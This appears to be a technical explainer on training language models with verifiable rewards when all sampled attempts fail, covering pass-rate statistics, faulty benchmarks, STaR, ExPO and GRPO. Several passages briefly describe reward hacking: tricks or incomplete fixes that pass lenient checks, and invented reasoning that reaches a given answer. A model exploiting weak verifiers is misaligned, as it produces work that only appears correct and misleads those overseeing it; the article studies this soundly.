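# Training a model on its own attempts when every attempt is wrong

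## How a model trains on its own attempts, and how often all of them fail

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of existing text. Most now add a later stage, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes its own solutions to problems whose results can be checked, mainly in mathematics and programming. A training program then adjusts the model to make solutions like the successful ones more probable.

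RLVR needs some of the model's attempts to succeed. On a hard enough problem, every solution the model samples is wrong. Depending on how the training program scores solutions, the model may then learn nothing, a wrong answer that was already probable, or a trick that gets past the check. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (*POPE*, 2026) ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on DAPO-MATH-17K, a widely used set of training problems. The model failed all 32 attempts on more than half of the problems.

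### One training step

Take the problem 17 × 24, whose answer is 408. A training step on it has four parts.

1. The model samples a group of attempts. An attempt (papers usually say "rollout") is one complete solution, working and answer together. Suppose four attempts end in 408, 308, 308 and 398. Both 308s come from adding 340 and 68 and dropping a carry; 398 comes from taking 17 × 4 to be 58.
2. A verifier scores each attempt. The verifier is whatever decides whether an attempt counts as correct. Here it compares the final answer with 408 and returns 1, 0, 0, 0.
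3. The training program keeps or weights the attempts. Some methods keep the correct ones and throw away the rest, while others, such as GRPO, weight each attempt by how far its score lies above or below the group's average.
4. The program updates the model. It slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its probabilities, so that attempts with a positive weight become more likely and those with a negative weight less so.

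The next step starts from the changed model, which reaches 408 a little more often. In practice, a group usually has 8 or 16 attempts, and each step covers many problems.

The group above is a mixed group, with both right and wrong attempts. Now suppose the four answers are 308, 308, 398 and 418. None matches the true answer, so this is an all-wrong group. Its effect depends on where the scores come from.

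If the attempts are scored against a trusted reference answer, all four score zero, so a method that compares attempts within the group gets no signal. Where no reference exists, a trainer can treat the most common answer among the attempts as correct. The label, called a pseudo-label, is then 308, which is wrong, and the update teaches the model to drop the carry. The third source of scores is an imperfect check, such as a suite of software tests that covers only part of what a program should do. In this example, a check that accepts any number above 400 ending in 8 would accept 418, so the update would reward a false positive.

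### Pass rate and the chance that every attempt fails

The pass rate p is the probability that a single attempt by the current model at a given problem is correct. If the model gets 17 × 24 right one time in ten, p is 0.1. Similarly, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. Papers also use pass@k for an observed result, so "pass@64 = 0" can mean that 64 actual attempts all failed, which doesn't show that p is zero.

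The training program never has access to p itself. With eight attempts per problem it gets one of nine results, from 0/8 to 8/8, as *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out. How often that result is zero follows from p and the size of the group. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. The attempts are separate random draws from the same model, so the probabilities multiply, and all K of them fail with probability

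(1 − p)^K.

It follows that pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table gives the chance of an all-wrong group for three pass rates.

| Pass rate p | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 64 | K = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.185 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

More attempts help a lot when the pass rate is one in ten, but very little when it is one in a thousand. At the lower rate, a trainer would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of getting at least one correct.

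These figures hold for one problem at a time. *I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that the right quantity for a whole training set is the average of (1 − p)^K over the problems, which can be far from what the average pass rate suggests. Suppose half the problems have a pass rate of 0.2 and the other half a pass rate of zero. The average pass rate is 0.1, for which the table gives 0.185 at 16 attempts. The actual share of all-wrong groups is 0.51, because every attempt at the second half fails. A training set can therefore have a respectable average pass rate even when the model gets nothing from a large share of the problems.

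### What zero successes in 128 attempts shows

Researchers usually identify hard problems by a model's repeated failure to solve them. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) kept only the mathematics problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got wrong in all 128 attempts. They call this threshold practical but stringent. Training directly on these problems brought only marginal gains.

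A run of 128 failures rules out large pass rates and leaves small ones open. To find the limit, set (1 − p)^128 equal to 0.05 and solve for p, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/128), or about 0.023. At any pass rate above that, 128 straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. So at 95% confidence the result is compatible with anything from zero up to about 2.3%. The same calculation gives a limit of 31% after 8 failures, 4.6% after 64 and 0.3% after 1,024. (Dividing 3 by the number of attempts comes close, except when the attempts are few.)

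A problem at the top of that range, with a pass rate of 2.3%, would produce at least one correct attempt in nearly a third of its groups of 16, which is plenty to learn from. But most problems that remain after such a filter seem to have pass rates well below the limit. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, found 147 problems out of 2,000 on which the small model Qwen3-1.7B had failed all 64 attempts, and then sampled fresh attempts from the same model. If the pass rates had been at the 4.6% limit, about 31% of the new groups of eight would have contained a success. Only 2.2% did, which corresponds to a pass rate of roughly 0.3% if the problems were equally hard.

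A weaker filter lets through more problems that the model can sometimes solve. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) took about 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had failed on all eight attempts, and sampled eight more attempts at each without any training in between. The model solved 9.5% of the problems at least once.

Problems can also go from solved to unsolved during training. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a fixed set of 1,024 problems and counted how many changed status between checkpoints, calling a problem solved if any attempt succeeded. In one continuation of the training, about 120 problems became solved and about 116 became unsolved. Some of this must be real change in the model. But a problem with a pass rate near one in a hundred will change status in both directions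 by chance alone, so a count of newly solved problems means little without the count of newly unsolved ones.

For these reasons, "unsolved" is best taken to mean that the model produced no correct attempt within a stated number of attempts and a stated length limit, not that it could never solve the problem.

### How large the unsolved share is

The measured shares differ widely. Lu and colleagues pooled about 78,000 mathematics problems from public training sets and sampled eight attempts at each from gpt-oss-120b. All eight attempts were wrong on 6.3% of the problems, and only some were wrong on 12.2%. All eight were right on the remaining four-fifths, and a method that learns from differences within a group learns nothing from those problems either.

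All of a model's attempts seem to fail more often in programming. SWE-Gym is a collection of real bug reports from GitHub, each paired with hidden tests that a correct repair should pass. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) drew the training tasks for *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* from a screened pool of SWE-Gym tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B had failed all eight attempts on 54% of that pool.

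Model size alone does not explain why the share of unsolved problems varies so much. Qwen3-1.7B left about 7% of Zhu and Han's competition problems unsolved, while the larger Qwen3-4B-Instruct left more than half of DAPO-MATH-17K unsolved. The problem sets differed, and so did the number of attempts (64 for the smaller model and 32 for the larger). A share of unsolved problems therefore means little unless the model, the problem set and the number of attempts are given with it.

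How often training returns to a problem also matters. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues on SWE-Gym, the model went through its tasks two and a half times, with eight attempts per task on each pass, or about 20 attempts per task in total. If a task's pass rate is 0.01, the model has an 82% chance of never solving it during the run, unless training on other tasks raises that rate.

### Too hard, cut short or broken

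A row of zeros can have three quite different causes.

The first is that the problem really is beyond the model. To isolate such cases, *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) gave eleven open base models of up to eight billion parameters 1,024 attempts each at every problem in a competition-style set. On 41 of the problems, all of the more than 11,000 attempts per problem failed. Better models can solve these problems, since the set included only problems for which o4-mini-high or GPT-5-mini, both stronger models, had reproduced the reference answer within two tries.

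Length limits are the second cause. Trainers cap the number of tokens in an attempt to save computing time, and an attempt at 17 × 24 that stops at "340 +" scores zero even if its arithmetic was correct up to that point. On a harder subset of their problems, Lu and colleagues raised the limit for gpt-oss-120b from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and the share of problems with no correct attempt fell by about two-thirds, from 33.1% to 10.6%. Qu and colleagues consider this kind of failure milder because, in their experience, models trained on such problems learn to compress their reasoning without having to discover anything new. They therefore let attempts run to 32,000 tokens before calling a problem hard.

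Finally, the problem may be broken, meaning that no honest attempt can pass because the statement, the reference answer or the tests are faulty. If the answer sheet lists 17 × 24 as 409, the correct answer, 408, will always be marked wrong. The software that checks the answer can also be at fault. Mayilvahanan and colleagues document checkers that reject "5, 3, 4" when the reference is "3, 4, 5", or reject a correct 4 because it doesn't follow the word "Answer:".

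In programming, the usual fault is a test that requires something the task never mentioned. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that human engineers had already screened for this fault. OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved these problems in 64 runs, and the audit found material faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

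Zhang and colleagues' audit of SWE-Gym found that, in its sample of original tasks, 74% of those the model never solved in eight attempts had a test that rejects correct repairs, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Two other language models made the first judgment, which is a reason for some doubt, but a verdict also required an alternative repair that ran and failed the tests. Human labels from a separate project show a similar gap (61% against 21%). Changes to the task descriptions gave stronger evidence. Adding a task's missing requirement raised the model's successes by an average of 2.1 out of eight, while results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. For one task, a single added sentence took the model from zero successes to seven. The 74% does overstate the share of strictly broken problems, since a test that rejects some correct repairs may accept others. Even so, it is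 hard to treat zero successes in this dataset as a sign that a task is difficult.

Mathematics problems can contain errors too, even when experts write them. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard original problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%.

A wrong reference answer gives every attempt a zero only if the model never produces that answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguish such references from wrong ones that the model sometimes produces. An answer sheet with 409 wastes the attempts, while one with 308 rewards those that drop the carry. Wasting attempts also hurts training. When the researchers replaced 10% of the references in a set of 800 problems with strings the model was unlikely to output,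 the trained model averaged 44.5% on six mathematics benchmarks. With half of the references replaced, it averaged 36.1%, though it also had only 400 problems with correct references left to learn from.

Tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes. A trainer who used the second kind would count some incomplete fixes as successes.

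Difficulty therefore depends on the problem, the model, the number of attempts and the length limit. When Lu and colleagues switched from GPT-5-nano to gpt-oss-120b, keeping the problems and the length limit the same, 32.3% of 15,470 problems moved between the never-solved, sometimes-solved and always-solved groups. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, describes a training recipe that accounts for this. Mistral expected its first, weaker model to throw out many hard but valid problems as unsolvable, so it trained a stronger one and had it grade the whole collection again, with 16 attempts per problem. It then removed problems on which most attempts gave the same answer and it differed from the reference, reasoning that the reference was probably wrong. That will often be true, but a model that usually drops the carry in 17 × 24 would give 308 on most attempts, and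 the rule would remove a sound problem with a correct reference answer.

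## STaR: keeping only the solutions that reach the right answer

The simplest way to train a model on its own attempts is to keep only the correct ones. *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a training loop that many later methods build on. Researchers had already trained models on written-out reasoning, but people had to write it by hand or generate it from templates. STaR needs only a set of problems with known answers and about ten worked examples.

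The model reads the worked examples and a new problem, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A program compares the answer with the reference and keeps the whole solution if they match. After the model has attempted every problem, the program fine-tunes it on the kept solutions, training it further to make them more probable. The fine-tuned model attempts the problems again, and the loop repeats until accuracy stops rising. Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original model, which limits overfitting.

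In this first version, the model makes one attempt per problem, choosing the most probable token at each step. A problem therefore yields a training example only if that attempt reaches the right answer. If the model drops the carry when computing 17 × 24, the problem yields no example, even if one in ten randomly sampled attempts would reach 408.

The researchers used GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. On sums of numbers with up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, while a baseline trained on 10,000 sums without the working reached 76.3%. On CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions about everyday life, the basic loop scored 68.8%, while GPT-J fine-tuned to give the answer directly scored 60.0%. On GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems, the basic loop scored 10.1% and the direct-answer model scored 5.8%.

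The models fine-tuned on bare answers for CommonsenseQA and GSM8K used every training problem, while the basic loop used 69.7% of those in CommonsenseQA and only 25.0% of those in GSM8K. Training on written reasoning evidently helped more than training on every problem, but three-quarters of the GSM8K problems contributed nothing. Zelikman and colleagues identify this as the loop's main limitation. The model learns nothing from problems it fails, so it stops improving when it stops solving new ones.

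A problem can still become solvable through training on other problems. In the addition task, the model generally did poorly on sums of a given length until it did well on sums one digit shorter. This works when hard problems reuse the steps of easier ones. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) instead simulates hard problems that require four difficult decisions and easy problems that require none. With GRPO training, the model reached 99.1% on the easy problems but stayed at 0.0% on the hard ones.

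### How the examples tilt towards easy problems

Suppose a training set has 100 problems in three classes, and the model makes 32 random attempts at each problem. The expected number of correct attempts in a class is 32 times the number of problems in that class times its pass rate.

| Class | Problems | Pass rate | Correct attempts | Kept, at most 10 per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 0.8 | 1,024 | 400 |
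| Medium | 40 | 0.2 | 256 | 253 |
| Hard | 20 | 0.005 | 3 | 3 |

The 20 hard problems are a fifth of the set but supply only about one in 400 of the correct attempts, and about 17 of them supply none. Easy problems supply 80%, although the model has the least to learn from them. The last column applies a limit that *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) adopted to reduce this imbalance. The limit cuts the easy share to 61% but raises the hard share only from 0.25% to 0.5%, because it removes surplus correct attempts without adding any for the hard problems.

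Real training sets show the same bias toward easy problems. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined part of MetaMathQA, a training set whose makers had sampled solutions from GPT-3.5 and kept the correct ones. The problems came from MATH, a set of competition problems that people graded by difficulty from level 1 to level 5. Level 5 is the largest class in MATH, yet it supplied only 10.5% of the sampled solutions, and 51.1% of its problems had no solution.

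Repeating the loop doesn't correct this. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) counted how often each question in a science dataset entered STaR's training data over ten rounds. Hard questions entered once or twice and easy ones 10 to 13 times. Across six datasets, 72.4% of the problems in the least-used quarter were still there three rounds later. The solutions also drift. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) found that a model's own training data were simpler than the original MATH set and its solutions generally shorter.

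### Why the signal fades with the pass rate

Part of the tilt comes from the goal of the training. Suppose each correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and each wrong attempt earns 0. The average reward on a problem is its pass rate p, so training to maximise reward means changing the model's parameters to raise p. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, gives the direction of change that raises the quantity fastest, and its length gives the rate of increase in that direction.

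Write π(y) for the probability that the model produces attempt y. The pass rate is the sum of these probabilities over all correct attempts:

p = Σ π(y), over correct y.

The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), so ∇π(y) can be replaced by π(y) ∇log π(y):

∇p = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y), over correct y.

Now multiply and divide by p:

∇p = p × Σ [π(y) / p] ∇log π(y), over correct y.

The fraction π(y) / p is the probability of attempt y given that the attempt is correct. The sum is therefore an average over correct attempts, and

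∇p = p × (average of ∇log π(y) over correct attempts).

Moving the model along the gradient ∇log π(y) makes one particular solution more probable, and the factor p scales down the average of these gradients. If the average gradients are about equally long, a hard problem from the table (p = 0.005) moves the model a fortieth as far as a medium one (p = 0.2). Even unlimited sampling would only give a more accurate estimate of the same small quantity.

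Zelikman and colleagues point out that STaR's filter approximates this gradient, since wrong attempts get a reward of zero and add nothing to the sum. Unlike the exact method, STaR picks the most probable token at each step and makes several updates on the same batch of solutions.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the factor p by maximizing log p instead of p. Since ∇log p = ∇p / p, the gradient is the average push over correct attempts. The method estimates this by summing the pushes from the correct attempts and dividing by the number of correct attempts, whereas the standard method divides by the number of all attempts. If no attempt is correct, the estimate is zero, so with N attempts the expected signal is the average push multiplied by pass@N. For a hard problem in the table and 32 attempts, that factor is 0.148, about 30 times the standard method's 0.005.

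*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that sampling until a fixed number of correct answers has been found also gives the gradient of log p. At p = 0, however, the sampling would never stop. The same paper expresses doubt that there is a rigorous reason to prefer the logarithm when a problem has many correct solutions. Either way, the weighting helps only after the model has produced a correct attempt.

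### Showing the model the answer

When the model fails a problem, Zelikman and colleagues mark the correct answer in the prompt and ask the model for reasoning that leads to it, a method they call rationalization. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. If the new solution ends in the right answer, the program deletes the hint and adds the solution to the training data, as if the model had found it without help.

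The derivation above suggests why this might work. The push is an average over correct solutions, and a model given the answer may be able to write such solutions without finding them by chance. For example, a model told that 17 × 24 is 408 may check its addition of 340 and 68 and find the missing carry.

Rationalization helped more on some tasks than others. On CommonsenseQA, it raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. The share of training problems used rose from 69.7% to 86.7%. In the addition task, the model could learn several lengths at once, and accuracy on two-digit sums rose from below 1% to 32% after one round. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, a difference of about eight of the 1,319 test problems, even though the run with rationalization had ten extra rounds of training. With hints, GPT-J solved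 just 0.5% of the GSM8K training set, so even when shown the answer it could rarely write a solution that reached it.

The main objection is that the model may invent a justification to fit the answer. It could write "340 + 68 = 308, so the answer is 408", and the solution would pass, because the check covers only the final answer, which the prompt already contains.

STaR's own samples include such cases. Asked where an American town's courthouse is likely to be, GPT-J wrote that the capital city is the location of a state's capital, and concluded that the answer was the centre of town. Zelikman and colleagues say some samples resemble template-matching more than reasoning. They also judged the reasoning written with hints to be about as good as what GPT-J wrote without hints before STaR training, so the poor reasoning came partly from GPT-J itself.

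Later researchers reported worse results. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues saw substantially more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning, though they give no figure. Koh and colleagues turned rationalization off for mathematics because it lowered performance. They also found 9% more flawed solutions among the accepted ones when they merely sampled hard problems more often, so hints are not the only cause of the problem.

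How much a check helps depends on which errors it can reject. In the simulation from *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, training directly on imperfect reference solutions stopped improving at 12.8% on the hard problems, because it reinforced the references' systematic errors. A method that used the references as guidance and kept only verified attempts reached 99.5%. It accepted an average of 7.4 guided attempts per run, which was enough because the same difficult decisions came up in many problems. Real problems may have fewer decisions in common, and a check on the final answer alone would let more errors through.

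Training on the correct output alone also avoids invented reasoning. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, had Qwen3-4B write short programs and predict each one's output four times. Programs with at least one wrong prediction went into the training set, paired with the output from running them, so even a program the model never got right supplied an example. After three rounds, accuracy on 2,340 new programs rose from 8.3% to 16.7%. Training once on the same amount of data from the starting model gave 14.6%, so most of the gain may not depend on repeated rounds. The method showed no gain on tasks in larger code repositories.

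### Giving hard problems more attempts

Singh and colleagues dropped the hints and relied on random sampling. Their method, ReST-EM, samples 32 solutions per MATH problem and 64 per programming problem, keeps up to ten correct ones for each, fine-tunes the original model on them, and repeats. STaR's developers had found that more random sampling made GPT-J worse, because more of its correct answers then came from bad reasoning. Singh and colleagues used Google's much stronger PaLM 2 models, which probably explains some of the difference.

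On the MATH test, ReST-EM raised accuracy by 5.9 points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and by 6.3 points for the largest. But the models produced a correct solution for only about 5,000 of the 7,500 training problems, so about a third of the problems added no solutions to the training data. Accuracy rose most on problems that the original model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. It rose less on problems the model solved less than 25% of the time, as one would expect if problems with lower pass rates provide less training signal.

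Tong and colleagues varied the number of attempts per problem. One of their two rules samples each problem until it has 40 correct solutions. The other sets a target in proportion to the problem's failure rate, up to 192 solutions for the hardest. In the example of 100 problems, the first rule would need about 50 attempts for each easy problem, 200 for each medium one and 8,000 for each hard one, so 94% of the attempts would go to the hard class. A cap on attempts stops the program from sampling forever on a problem with a pass rate of zero.

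They compared these rules with ordinary sampling, using training sets of equal size. The second rule raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 34.3% to 38.8% for Mistral-7B and from 35.2% to 39.7% for Llama3-8B. The gain was only about one point for the stronger DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama3-70B, and all four models did slightly worse on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark. Guaranteeing one solution for every hard problem barely improved accuracy on MATH, so the training set seems to need many solutions to each of these problems.

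The sampling took about 150 million attempts and 160 days of computing on one A100, a data-centre chip. The attempts came from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a specialised mathematics model, rather than from the models being trained. More than 95% of the problems reached their target because that model could solve nearly all of them given enough tries. With a model whose own pass rate is close to zero, the same rules would mostly produce more failures.

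### ExPO: explanations that start from the answer

*ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) returns to the idea of showing the model the answer and combines it with newer training methods, including GRPO. The model writes an explanation while it can see the answer. An added training term then makes that explanation and answer more probable when the model sees only the question. When every attempt in a group is wrong, GRPO has no better attempt to compare with the others, but the model now has at least one solution to imitate.

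Zhou and colleagues argue that a useful solution must meet two conditions. First, the model should already find it fairly probable, because training on a very improbable text does little to improve its other outputs. Second, the solution's reasoning should make the correct answer more likely than the model's ordinary reasoning does. An expert's solution often fails the first condition, and an ordinary wrong attempt fails the second.

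They also prove that explanations meet the second condition on average. Let X be the probability that the model gives the right answer after a particular piece of reasoning. The average of X over ordinary reasoning is the pass rate, E[X]. Under Bayes' rule, knowing the answer multiplies the probability of each piece of reasoning by X / E[X], so the average of X over explanations is E[X²] / E[X], which is never smaller than E[X]. If half of the model's reasoning leads to the right answer with probability 0.2 and the other half never does, the ordinary average is 0.1 and the average over explanations is 0.2. But the proof assumes that a model shown the answer follows Bayes' rule exactly, and a model isn't doing that when it writes "340 + 68 = 308, so the answer is 408".

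We therefore need experiments to tell whether explanations help. Zhou and colleagues trained two small models on only the level-5 MATH problems, where GRPO rarely finds a correct attempt. Both models did better on level-5 test problems with ExPO than with plain GRPO or GRPO with added expert solutions. They also trained on the whole of MATH and split the test results by level. The table gives the share of test problems that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved at least once.

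| Model | Attempts | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExPO with GRPO | 4 | 96% | 86% | 76% | 23% |
| GRPO with expert solutions | 4 | 95% | 83% | 65% | 12% |
| GRPO | 4 | 91% | 77% | 39% | 2% |
| Before training | 128 | 97% | 80% | 42% | 9% |

The methods barely differ on level 1, and ExPO's advantage is largest on levels 4 and 5. These results are also the best reply to the objection about invented justifications, because the model sees no answers during the test, and explanations that only justified a known answer should not have helped it with new problems. The comparison with expert solutions also matters, because that version had an added imitation term too and differed in who wrote the reasoning.

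On level 5, the trained model solved more problems with four attempts at each than the original model did with 128. Training seems to have done more than sharpen the model, which would only make it more certain of answers it already preferred. But this doesn't prove that the original model couldn't solve the new problems, since it could fail 128 times on a problem and still have a small chance of solving it. Its score was also still rising steeply, from 4% at 64 attempts to 9% at 128.

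The advantage over expert solutions is also less uniform than it appears from the table. Zhou and colleagues ran eight comparisons with DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse solutions. Explanations did better in seven, but expert solutions did better on MATH for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct when training used fresh samples (53.6% against 50.2%).

The explanations may still be flawed. Zhou and colleagues expect the reinforcement part of the training to correct them through further attempts, and suggest gradually reducing the weight on imitation. They also concede that if a model can't reason better even when given the answer, the problem is probably too hard for this kind of training. Qu and colleagues use part of a known solution as the hint instead of the bare answer, and have the model continue from there.

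## GRPO and DAPO: no update from a group in which every attempt fails

STaR and its successors discard wrong attempts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is now one of the most widely used RLVR methods. GRPO learns from both correct and wrong attempts by comparing each one with the rest of its group, so it gets no signal when every attempt in the group is wrong.

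### The advantage

GRPO gives each attempt an advantage, a number that sets the direction and size of the attempt's effect on the model. For an attempt with score r, the advantage is

A = (r − μ) / σ.

Here μ is the average score in the group and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. If every score is 0 or 1, μ is the fraction of correct attempts, and σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage.

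Suppose the model makes eight attempts at 17 × 24. The table shows the advantages for three possible results.

| Correct attempts | μ | σ | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |

When all eight attempts are wrong, the formula gives 0/0. Training programs avoid dividing by zero by adding a tiny constant to σ or, as in *ExTra* (2026), by setting the advantage to zero directly. Either way, all eight attempts get an advantage of zero. Giving wrong answers a lower score doesn't change this. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a widely copied training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scores a wrong answer as −1, but the average of an all-wrong group is then also −1, and subtracting it still leaves zero.

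With one correct attempt, the success gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = 2.65 and each failure gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 = −0.38. The seven negative values together equal the positive one in size. The update makes the solution that ends in 408 much more probable and each of the others slightly less probable.

The value for a lone success follows from the size of the group. With G attempts and one success, the average score is 1/G, and

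σ = √[(1/G)(1 − 1/G)] = √(G − 1) / G.

The success lies (G − 1)/G above the average. Dividing by σ gives

A = [(G − 1)/G] ÷ [√(G − 1)/G] = √(G − 1).

That is 2.65 for a group of eight, 3.87 for 16 and 7.94 for 64. The formula also applies to a lucky guess that matches the reference, so a lone success can do harm, as a later section shows.

A large advantage for one attempt doesn't mean a large update from the whole group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong scores the group's update equals

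σ × (average push from the correct attempts − average push from the wrong ones),

where the push from an attempt is the gradient of its log-probability, as in the derivation for STaR. For groups of eight, σ is 0.33 with one success and 0.5 with four. If the two pushes differ by about the same amount in both cases, the group with one success moves the model two-thirds as far as the evenly split group.

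A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the average but doesn't divide by σ, so hard problems count for less. The factor becomes σ² instead of σ, and the group with one success moves the model only 44% as far as the evenly split one. Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 problems, and GRPO raised the pass rate on the hardest of them while Dr. GRPO stalled. However, each simulated problem was only an adjustable probability of success, with no reasoning to get right or wrong. Under either method, the factor is zero when every attempt fails.

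### What still moves the model

The original version of GRPO has a second term, the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards an earlier version of itself. *DeepSeekMath* gave it a weight of 0.04. The penalty compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to the sampled tokens, so it applies whatever the scores are. In an all-wrong group it is the only term left, and it contains no information about the answer. If earlier steps had raised the chance of reaching 408, the penalty would tend to lower it again.

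Many later recipes leave out the KL penalty. *DAPO* drops it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started, and Qu and colleagues also train without it by default. Without it, an all-wrong group contributes nothing to the update.

The model may still change when every attempt in a step is wrong, because some parameter changes don't depend on the current attempts. Common optimisers, the programs that turn gradients into parameter changes, carry over part of the earlier updates (momentum), and many also shrink the parameters slightly at each step (weight decay).

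### Methods with a different baseline

The average that GRPO subtracts is called a baseline. Removing it doesn't help if wrong attempts score 0, as with STaR's filter. Another common choice is the leave-one-out baseline, which subtracts the average score of the other seven attempts from each attempt's score. In an all-wrong group the result is again 0 − 0, and Bay and Yearick show that this method differs from subtracting the full average only by a constant factor.

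A learned baseline can produce an update even when every attempt fails. PPO, the method from which GRPO derives, trains a second model, called a value model, to predict the final score from the text so far. If it predicts 0.3 for 17 × 24, an attempt that scores 0 is 0.3 worse than expected, so all eight wrong attempts become less probable. Depending on its settings, PPO can spread this penalty over the tokens that led to the failure or concentrate it where the prediction fell, ideally where the model dropped the carry.

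The signal lasts only while the value model's predictions are too high. The value model learns from the same failures, and once it predicts 0 for the problem, the advantages are zero here too. Pushing the model away from 308 also doesn't teach it how to reach 408. The next section discusses whether such pushes are useful at all.

*DeepSeekMath* dropped the value model because it is typically about as large as the model in training, so it takes a lot of memory and computation, and because it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token gets a score. But *DeepSeekMath* also scored attempts with a learned reward model, which gives graded scores, so eight wrong attempts would rarely get exactly the same score. The exact zeros came with the switch to verifiers that return only right or wrong.

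Partial credit can restore some of the differences in score within a group. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) trains models to write fast programs for AMD's graphics chips. It considers a pass rate of 0.06, at which the formula predicts that all eight attempts in a group will fail 61% of the time. It proposes extra credit for programs that compile. Some all-wrong groups then have unequal scores, but the model learns from them only how to write programs that compile.

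### How often groups are empty

All-correct groups give no update either, so both kinds are "empty" in this sense. The average pass rate is again a poor guide to how many there are. If half the problems have a pass rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.01, the average of 0.455 suggests that only 0.8% of groups of eight are all wrong. The actual share is

(0.1⁸ + 0.99⁸) / 2 = 46%.

This happens because (1 − p)⁸ falls steeply near p = 0 and then flattens out, so spreading the pass rates around a fixed average raises the average of (1 − p)⁸. Another 22% of the groups come from the easy half and are all correct, so about two-thirds of all groups produce no update.

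Measured shares of empty groups are also high. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the scores at every step of a standard GRPO run on MATH in *EP-GRPO*. He, Sun and colleagues (2026) did the same for a range of models in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, and named the share of empty groups the advantage collapse rate. The figures below are for groups of eight and include all-correct groups.

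| Source | Model and problems | Empty groups |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | GRPO run on MATH | 58.8% |
| He and colleagues | Six Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), 500 MATH problems of middling difficulty | 28–45% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, short Python exercises | 41% |
| Bay and Yearick | Calculated from recorded pass rates on 215,608 problems in Big-Math | 44% |

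The share in the first row rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. All-correct groups probably explain much of the rise, since *DAPO* reports that they become steadily more common as the model improves.

He and colleagues report the two kinds separately for one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Of its groups, 24.8% were all wrong and 15.2% were all right. The first figure is surprisingly high, because they had chosen problems that this same model solved 30% to 50% of the time. Even at a pass rate of 30%, only 6% of groups of eight should be all wrong. Many of the problems labeled "middling difficulty" were evidently much harder for the model under training conditions. He and colleagues may have used too few attempts to measure the pass rates well, or different sampling settings.

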